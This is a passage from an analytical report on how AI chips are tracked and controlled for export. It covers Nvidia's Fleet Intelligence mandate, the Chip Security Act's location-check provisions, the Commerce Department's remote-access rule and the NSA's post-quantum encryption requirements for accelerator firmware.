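The first reported requirement came in early November. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Bloomberg report, said that companies in the region now had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

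Nvidia's statement of 30 November went much further, covering all non-US neoclouds. Nvidia said the purpose was to verify the identity and location of products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The launch post had described the service as optional less than a year earlier.

The timing suggests Nvidia was responding to political pressure. Chief executive Jensen Huang was due before Congress the next day to explain how Nvidia's chips had reached China (Stanciuc, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, 2026). Lawmakers were also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia's trade association had called such checks "potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately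 told him it could do them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

### How the software works

The operator of a data centre installs a program, called the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator creates an enrolment token and runs a command that connects the server to Nvidia's service and names its "compute zone", usually a data centre or region. The server should appear on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.

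After that, the agent sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, use and errors. It can read a machine's settings but not change them.

On newer chips, the service also checks that each GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it.

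Passing attestation shows that a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware answered, but not where the GPU was. For location, the service relies on the compute zone, which the operator names. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* says that users can also edit the zone's GPS coordinates. An attested GPU could therefore appear in the wrong place because of a typing error or a false entry.

Network delay could provide a more independent check. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the delay covers the trip in both directions, so a GPU whose reply arrives two milliseconds after the request is at most 200 kilometres away. Indirect routes and other delays in real networks make the estimate less precise.

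PC Guide reported that the resulting location was about as accurate as one guessed from an IP address. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish it from neighboring Johor, Malaysia.

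It is unclear how much Fleet Intelligence relies on this method. Press reports say it uses network delay, but Nvidia's guides to enrolment and grouping describe only the location the operator declares. The difference matters for an audit because a declared location is only as reliable as the operator declaring it.

### Which chips it supports

Nvidia's May announcement listed three generations of chips. The *Fleet Intelligence* release notes later added two older generations, which the service had previously rejected.

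| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, from version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40 | Yes, from version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says that attestation works only when confidential-computing mode is off. Systems using that mode, which protects a customer's data from the company running the server, need a different check.

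The missing attestation for Hopper seems to be a limit of Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip. Intel (2026) documents attestation for the H100 in confidential-computing mode through Intel's own service, so Nvidia could perhaps add something similar.

Fleet Intelligence cannot attest A100s, H100s or chips from the Ada Lovelace generation, all of which smugglers have already traded. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found these chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

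### Why it could reach chips already sold

Caliptra has to be built into a chip before it leaves the factory. Fleet Intelligence needs only a package on the server and a fairly recent driver, so an operator could add it to an A100 from 2020. It activates hardware that owners already have, and the share of GPUs enrolled could rise as fast as operators install the software.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says other developers also have working prototypes of location checks on H100s.

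It is less certain that the mandate will reach those older chips, because the statement doesn't specify whether a neocloud must enrol its whole fleet or only new purchases. If only new purchases count, the installed base will change only as fast as new chips are sold, and the advantage of using software will mostly disappear.

### What Nvidia can withhold

A GPU runs just as well without the agent, so Nvidia's leverage comes from its control over future supply. Partner status brings public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware. This is similar to the Windows logo, except that Nvidia approves companies instead of machine designs and offers access to chips as well as a label.

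At least one supplier says it would use the tool if promising to do so helped win approval for GPUs. "By all means, we're going to do it," Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Nvidia reportedly uses its control over supply in other ways, too. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers and told cloud providers that at least 51% of the computing they sell must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia can also stop selling to a company, as it did with the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed.

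This gives Nvidia the most influence over companies that need its next generation of chips. A neocloud that has bought all it wants loses little by refusing, and a smuggler who already has the chips can leave the agent off. Nvidia also often deals with the final owner only indirectly. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

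Fleet Intelligence could still help find chips that go missing from an enrolled company, because they would stop reporting. But Nvidia would first need to know which chips that company should have, and it may not know this for chips that passed through several resellers.

### How many GPUs 100,000 is

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked the number and that Nvidia gave no total to compare it with.

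Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre GPUs. If five million are in use worldwide, which is probably a low guess, the software covers about 2% of them. But the requirement applies only to non-US neoclouds. If they own a tenth of the five million, or 500,000 GPUs, the software covers at most about a fifth of their GPUs. That ceiling would be 40% if they owned a twentieth of the total and 8% if they owned a quarter.

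Each ceiling assumes that every enrolled GPU belongs to a non-US neocloud. The true share is surely lower, because Lambda, one of the early users, is an American company.

The figure of 100,000 GPUs is also small compared with two others. Nvidia wrote in May that its own DGX Cloud fleet contained "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", so the software covers at most about half as many. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would buy about 115,000 GPUs, so Megaspeed alone may have bought more than the software covers.

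### What Nvidia has not published

The statement gives no start date and does not list the chips it covers. It does not define a neocloud or specify whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Voltgrid News reasonably describes enrolment as a condition of buying, but Nvidia has not said it will refuse to supply a neocloud that declines.

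TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also notes that Nvidia has not explained how the geographical check will work in an audit. An auditor might receive an inventory report, which Nvidia can sign digitally. The signature could show that nobody altered the report after it was signed, but it would not prove that the operator entered the right location.

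According to an earlier manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers could choose how long the service kept their data, with a default of 365 days. Nvidia has not announced a minimum retention period for companies that must use the service, or said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Until Nvidia settles these points, the mandate is mostly a public commitment, because neoclouds don't know when they must comply and outsiders can't tell whether they have.

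### The operator controls the agent

The company under suspicion installs the software agent, states where the chips are and can uninstall the agent. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Reports from an honest operator can help find theft or mistakes, but a dishonest operator is the more serious problem for export controls.

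Nvidia says that, as well as using the software, it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be. But inspectors can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers to help divert about $2.5 billion of equipment, with the real hardware going to China after inspections.

Attestation could make that kind of deception harder, since an empty case can't produce a valid signature from a GPU. An inspector who sees a machine and checks its signed identity on the spot has much better evidence than either method provides alone. This works only if the inspector controls the check and the chips support attestation.

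Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a permitted country without moving any hardware, so Nvidia says it will also apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

### A seller policing its own sales

Nvidia earns money on each chip it sells and loses a customer when it finds diversion. This worries lawmakers, and the case of Megaspeed shows why. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Korea Times reports that the listing came after some inspections were obstructed. Yet in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

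A year later Huang was still defending Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, saying, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". By 3 December 2026 he was telling senators that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. He also acknowledged not telling Nvidia's board about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

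House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said after questioning the general counsel that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, chairman Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

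As part of its response, Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board, and the board has formed a committee on export controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with government.

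These changes may improve Nvidia's internal checks, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Nvidia still writes the software, verifies the attestations and decides which customers get chips. In Call of Duty, by comparison, Microsoft's servers check the PC and Activision decides whether the player can play. BIS audits could provide some of that separation between checking and deciding if the agency can test the location evidence itself.

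### Distrust abroad

Foreign customers worry instead that an American supplier under pressure from Washington will monitor their data centres. Nvidia anticipated this in December 2025, when it said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It also stressed that customers could choose whether to install the agent, a choice non-US neoclouds will no longer have.

Nvidia's other assurances still apply. The agent is read-only and Nvidia has published its source code, so a customer can check what it collects and write sample output to a local file. But the code doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data it receives. A neocloud might reasonably hesitate to share its utilisation figures, for example, because a supplier that knows how busy a customer's GPUs are can guess how urgently that customer needs more.

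Honest companies may also resent the extra scrutiny. Rudometkin supported safeguards against smugglers, but worried that the new US export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". His customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks, he said, and now faced another layer of compliance. A neocloud in that position will probably still install Fleet Intelligence as long as it has no good alternative to Nvidia's chips. If a competitor offers comparable chips without the same requirement, Nvidia will find it harder to insist on it.

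## Location checks as a condition of exporting AI chips

The Chip Security Act would require location checks through export law, which every American chip designer has to obey. Nvidia's own terms have less reach, because a neocloud that dislikes them can look for another supplier. After the Act's first deadline, it would be illegal to export an advanced AI chip without an approved way to check that it had not ended up in a country such as China. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, although congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

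### Export permission as a lever

Exporters already need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and BIS can refuse. Because exporters cannot presume approval, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) does not count new licence conditions as "mandates" under the federal law on unfunded mandates. The distinction hardly matters to a chip maker, which loses the sale if it rejects the condition.

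The Act would also cover companies that don't need a licence, and CBO does count that part as a mandate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft by the bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, applies to exports to any foreign country, including allies. It also applies to moving a chip between foreign countries or transferring it to a new user within one.

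An export rule, like Microsoft's certification of new PCs, takes effect when a product ships. PC makers could still sell uncertified PCs, whereas wilfully breaking export law is a crime. The rule would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would cover chips already in foreign data centres only if their owners moved or sold them. Smugglers would ignore it. The rule can mainly ensure that new chips leave the country with some location check, so that someone notices if they disappear.

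### From the first bill to the defence bill

Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

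The deadlines in the Chip Security Act grew longer as the bill was revised. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first version with the committee text. Rehman claims no legal experience but quotes the committee text at length. The table also includes the August 2025 draft, and all times run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
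| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Commerce Department finishes studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the study finds suitable ones | Compulsory, up to 2 years after the study | Optional, up to 2 years after the study |

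If the president signed the committee text at the end of December 2026, the basic mechanism would be due by the end of 2027 and the study a year later. A requirement for stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could act sooner.

The change from compulsory to optional probably matters more than the extra months. A chip designer planning a product for 2030 has little reason to add a stronger mechanism now if the department may never require one. PC makers faced similar uncertainty after Microsoft cancelled its first TPM 2.0 deadline.

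Congress kept revising the bill after March. In mid-2026 Huizenga proposed another version for the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) begins with a study of possible mechanisms, which would start on the day of enactment. Lawmakers were circulating further revisions in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

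On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding the Act to the defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". They did not say which version had been changed, and Congress had not yet released the final text, so the deadlines in the table are provisional.

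Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, which makes the Act likely to become law. But the White House can still lobby for changes at this stage, and in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to strip a different chip measure from the defence bill. If the Act were dropped again, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

### Inspections, declarations or software

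The Act probably wouldn't require anything new in the chip. The August draft defines a "chip security mechanism" as something in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure, and gives these examples:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic declarations by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still has all its chips and controls them securely
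- "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a trusted server
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can verify location with significant confidence

The committee text still accepts inspections and inventories, and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Compliance therefore can't depend on a new chip design, which makes a one-year deadline plausible. Microsoft gave PC makers about a year for Secure Boot, which also needed no new chip.

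The option to make declarations would suit the largest American cloud companies, which could keep sending chips to their own foreign data centres with paperwork alone if the department accepted their controls. Foreign companies would then bear most of the cost of technical checks. This division may be sensible, since a hyperscaler has little reason to smuggle its own servers, but it means that full compliance with the Act might put location software on only some exported chips.

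Rehman points out that the bill calls inspections "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers would do so.

If foreign competitors benefited, the August draft also allowed the department to extend US controls to foreign-made AI chips and, if that failed to stop them from undermining the Act, to waive the Act's requirements after notifying Congress. Whether this provision survived is not public.

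### What a ping can establish

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which relays a report in IEEE Spectrum, describes the method as timing a signal between a chip and several reference servers around the world. In a typical design, a reference server, or "landmark", sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

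At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a chip that replies to a landmark within t milliseconds is at most 100t kilometres from it. Each reply time therefore gives a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds would place the chip within 500 kilometres of Singapore and rule out China.

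An operator can't make the signal travel faster, and delaying a reply only makes the chip look further away, which would raise suspicion. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would need to extract its key and install it in a machine in Singapore, or get something else near the landmark to sign on the chip's behalf. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. It also depends on a good network, because a chip in its approved location may fail the check if its connection is slow.

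The committee text suits this method better than the August draft. The draft required "location verification", while the committee text requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. A ping that can exclude China is useful for this even if it can't distinguish Singapore from Johor.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the main methods of checking where chips are by whether regulators can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily they can repeat it. CSET judges pings more robust than inventory software, other kinds of geolocation, video inspections, or asking owners to mail in chips for examination. It recommends running pings through a central system and using physical inspections to follow up leads.

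CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, and the advantage grows with the number of chips in use. This is expected because most of the cost of a ping system comes from building and securing it, whereas every inspection needs another visit.

The authors are much less enthusiastic about what location checks would achieve. They expect the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn of "significant shortcomings" that they think have received too little attention.

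A failed check does not prove smuggling, because repairs and network faults can also cause failures. Suppose the system covers a million exported chips, smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them, and 1% of the rest fail the check in a given month. BIS would receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most 2,000 real ones, so no more than one alarm in six would be genuine. If smugglers had diverted 20,000 chips, up to two-thirds of the alarms would be genuine. These figures are only illustrative, and alarms from one data centre would probably arrive together, which would reduce the number of visits. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency might still lack the time to investigate many alarms.

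A chip may also change hands several times, leaving nobody sure where it should be. CSET therefore recommends making a single party responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, whether BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. The Megaspeed case supports this advice. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporting that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, five months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company. If the records are right, Megaspeed still obtained the chips through someone else after direct sales ended.

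CSET also wants an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the servers, so that a company with an interest in the result does not control the evidence. Nvidia's requirement that foreign cloud providers report where chips are does not meet that standard, because Nvidia runs the service itself. The requirement might still satisfy the Act, which Eastland describes as accepting either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", although CSET ranks inventory tools below pings.

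CSET would let companies choose their own method at first and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one. The bill has a similar sequence. But many companies will presumably choose the cheapest method, so the compliance rate could be high in the first years even if the checks are weak.

### Whether the checks are feasible

When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said the necessary technology already existed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts told Reuters the same.

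Nvidia reportedly told congressional staff the opposite that year. Former staffers told Semafor, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, that Nvidia called the requirement impossible without entirely new technology and said smugglers could easily fake the results. One said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

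Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could implement chip tracking, and he recalled its representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the interview, stresses that this is one lawmaker's word. Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and he did not ask why the company wasn't already tracking its chips voluntarily. He also wants the bill to pass, so his account alone shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

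The evidence that the checks work is better for ordinary customers' chips. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that its monitoring software could indicate which country a chip was in. When the industry association called the checks "potentially infeasible" three months later, that claim was already hard to defend.

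The criticism that the checks were untested was fairer. A demonstration on cooperative machines shows little about how they would perform on a million chips, some of them owned by people trying to defeat the system. Nvidia's warning about faked results is also partly justified for locations that customers report themselves, but much less so for a signed reply to a nearby landmark. The disagreement is partly about whether "feasible" means easy to build or able to withstand a determined smuggler.

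The industry also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates the protection in the August draft, under which nothing in the Act may be construed as requiring the Commerce Department to impose a kill switch or mandate hardware-based location checks. This wording alone does not prohibit the department from doing either.

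Nvidia objected mostly to a kill switch, which is more intrusive than what the bill requires. A ping can check a chip's location without one. But a kill switch may return as a proposal. Foster's original plan in 2025 included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and Bot Mutiny reports that he intends to propose next year that advanced GPUs verify a licence before connecting. That condition of use would be much stronger than a location check, because it would make a smuggled chip useless, while a location check would only raise suspicion about it.

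By October 2026 Nvidia was questioning whether tracking was needed. Asked whether its software could prevent smuggling, the company replied that investigators had found "insignificant diversion", a tiny amount compared with China's own computing power. CSET considers the diversion indisputable but its volume unknown. Individual cases can be large. According to El Español, US authorities arrested a man on 1 October who was accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers on paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. No published estimate of smuggling is good enough to show whether the benefits of tracking exceed its cost.

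Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest too. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* relays an NBC News report that six companies specialising in tracking sensitive shipments had written in favour of the bill, which would presumably bring them new customers.

### The remote-access rule

Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, addresses this. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent in those places also count.

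The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 has a published speed of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores roughly 15,800, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites.

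Unlike the Chip Security Act's basic requirement, this rule applies to chips that are already installed and stay where they are. If a foreign data centre starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company, it needs BIS's permission, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

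BIS enforces the rule through records instead of anything in the hardware. Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A neocloud that keeps poor records therefore risks losing its supply of chips. The rule sets a condition on how owners use their chips but requires no security feature, so it is not a hardware mandate.

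The rule's legal basis is less secure than that of ordinary export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this authority. Both facts will help anyone who challenges the rule in court. Nvidia backs legislation to put the authority in federal law, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

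### Licence conditions without a new law

The same rule extended BIS's licensing to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have a US headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS could now make location checks a condition of licences for these countries without waiting for the Chip Security Act. No published licence condition seems to require them yet.

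In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, and the conditions discussed for those sales are the best documented. Location matters less here because the chips may lawfully go to China, so officials focused on who would use them. According to Semafor's account in Freedom Bunker, they wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's general counsel called the first condition a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS said that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies and often change them in response to legitimate business concerns.

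It is unclear which terms remained or how well they would have worked. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

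## Governments and AI developers as buyers of AI accelerators

An export rule can require a chip feature even if no customer wants it. Buyers can make their own demands without a new law, but they have little reason to pay for a feature that doesn't help them. The US government already has a purchasing rule on encryption, with a set date, that should affect data-centre chips. AI developers have described the accelerator security they would like, mainly to protect their models, but none seems to have published a condition that suppliers must meet.

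### What the NSA requires from 2027

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one large enough, and experts disagree about when anyone will. The NSA wants replacements early because the systems it protects often stay in use for decades.

The National Security Agency's (NSA's) list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), applies to national security systems, which include computers used for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. According to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), new purchases for these systems must comply by 1 January 2027 "unless otherwise noted".

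| Task | What CNSA 2.0 allows |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeing on a secret key | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signing anything, including firmware | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware only | LMS or XMSS, as alternatives |
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys |
| Computing a short fingerprint of data | SHA-384 or SHA-512; two SHA-3 versions for checks inside a device |

The algorithms in the last two rows hardly differ from those in the previous suite, CNSA 1.0. Most of the work is in the first three rows, whose algorithms replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

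Unlike the 2007 TPM memo, the policy also covers equipment already in use. By the end of 2030, owners must phase out anything that can't support the new algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must be using those algorithms.

The NSA first published the suite in 2022. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* dates the binding policy, CNSSP 15, to 4 March 2025, which gave suppliers just under 22 months' lead time. The agency's wording has become firmer. In slides from January 2025, the NSA's Morgan Stern described new purchases as "expected to be capable" of quantum resistance (Stern, 2025). Fourteen months later, Stern (2026) wrote that they "must be" quantum-resistant.

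### Why firmware comes first

An accelerator checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. Someone with a large quantum computer could work out the manufacturer's private signing key from the public key and sign malicious firmware, which the accelerator would then accept. An update may not fix this, because the code that makes the first check is often in memory that nobody can change.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have this kind of first check. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory and sets up the chain of trust before any other firmware can run. If the code in that memory accepts only older signatures, the only complete fix is to replace the GPU.

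The problem also affects purchases made before the deadline. An accelerator bought in 2026 for five years of use would still be running at the 2030 phase-out date. Stern advised in 2025 that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which probably means that its root of trust needs a quantum-resistant signature from the start.

The NSA allowed LMS and XMSS for this purpose because their standard was ready earlier and cryptographers had studied them for a long time. However, each key can sign only a limited number of times. An LMS key built as a tree of height h contains 2^h one-time keys, so a tree of height 10 gives 1,024 signatures. Using a one-time key twice can let an attacker forge a signature, so the signer has to keep careful records of which keys it has used. A chip maker can manage this because it signs relatively few firmware releases.

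### How firm the 2027 date is

The date is a default, and the NSA can set different timetables for particular products. The most important exception comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees independent testing of commercial products. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) says that all commercial IT products bought for national security systems must comply with NIAP's requirements.

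NIAP will enforce the new algorithms later than CNSSP 15 suggests. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a testing company's account of NIAP's Policy Letter 33, gives these dates:

| From | NIAP's rule |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | New evaluations require at least CNSA 1.0, which is not quantum-resistant |
| 1 July 2027 | Products that fail CNSA 1.0 cannot join the approved list |
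| 1 January 2028 | New evaluations require CNSA 2.0 for every cryptographic function |
| 1 January 2029 | Products that fail CNSA 2.0 cannot join the approved list |

A product with the older algorithms could therefore enter evaluation in late 2027 and join the approved list in 2028. Buyers still have to follow CNSSP 15, but the NSA says a product's testing profile can note an exception. Some buyers will presumably keep purchasing older technology through 2028.

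atsec nevertheless presents the letter as a speed-up, since earlier deadlines for particular technologies ran from 2030 to 2033. NIAP will also give CNSA 2.0 products priority for testing, which rewards suppliers that move before they have to.

System owners can ask for waivers, although the latest version of CNSSP 15 cancelled those granted over the previous eight years. Officials who approve systems must report any departure from the rules to the NSA. These reports should at least create the central record that the TPM memo lacked.

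The timetable could change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (June 2026) kept CNSSP 15 as the standard but also recognised any successor policy and interim guidance from the NSA's director. It ordered a review of all policies for national security systems, with any changes due around the end of 2026, when the purchasing date arrives.

It is also unclear who would have to prove that an accelerator complies. The NSA requires software update mechanisms to use CNSA 2.0, so a chip that checks signed firmware appears to fall under the rule. But NIAP tests products against profiles written for each product type, and a server maker may have to prove compliance for the accelerators inside its machine.

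### Which data-centre chips changed

The best evidence that the NSA influenced a chip design comes from Caliptra, the shared root of trust that Microsoft and Google back. NIST defines ML-KEM in three strengths, but Caliptra's encryption block supports only the strongest. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* notes that the NSA's CNSA 2.0 allows no other strength.

The rest of the Caliptra roadmap also follows the NSA's list. Version 1.0 could check LMS signatures in firmware, 2.0 added ML-DSA-87, and 2.1 added ML-KEM-1024. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), version 2.1 also protects both newer algorithms against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's power use.

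Caliptra's designers would very likely have added post-quantum algorithms without the NSA's rule, because NIST was standardising them for everyone. The rule probably led them to choose the strongest versions, and may have added some urgency. As with Caliptra's other features, a published design doesn't show that any accelerator on sale includes these algorithms.

Intel's plans are harder to attribute to the rule. Intel's *Securing the Future* says the company is deploying CNSA 2.0 algorithms for processor firmware and will make all new platforms fully compliant with post-quantum standards by 2030. But Intel had worked on those standards since 2016 and sold its first products with some quantum-resistant features in 2023. It must have designed those products largely before the NSA published CNSA 2.0 in late 2022. Its 2030 target also matches the phase-out date better than the 2027 purchasing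 date.

That plan concerns processors and the platforms around them. Neither Nvidia nor AMD seems to have published a date by which its AI accelerators will comply, so a government buyer planning a 2027 purchase would have to ask the companies.

### Rules for the rest of the government

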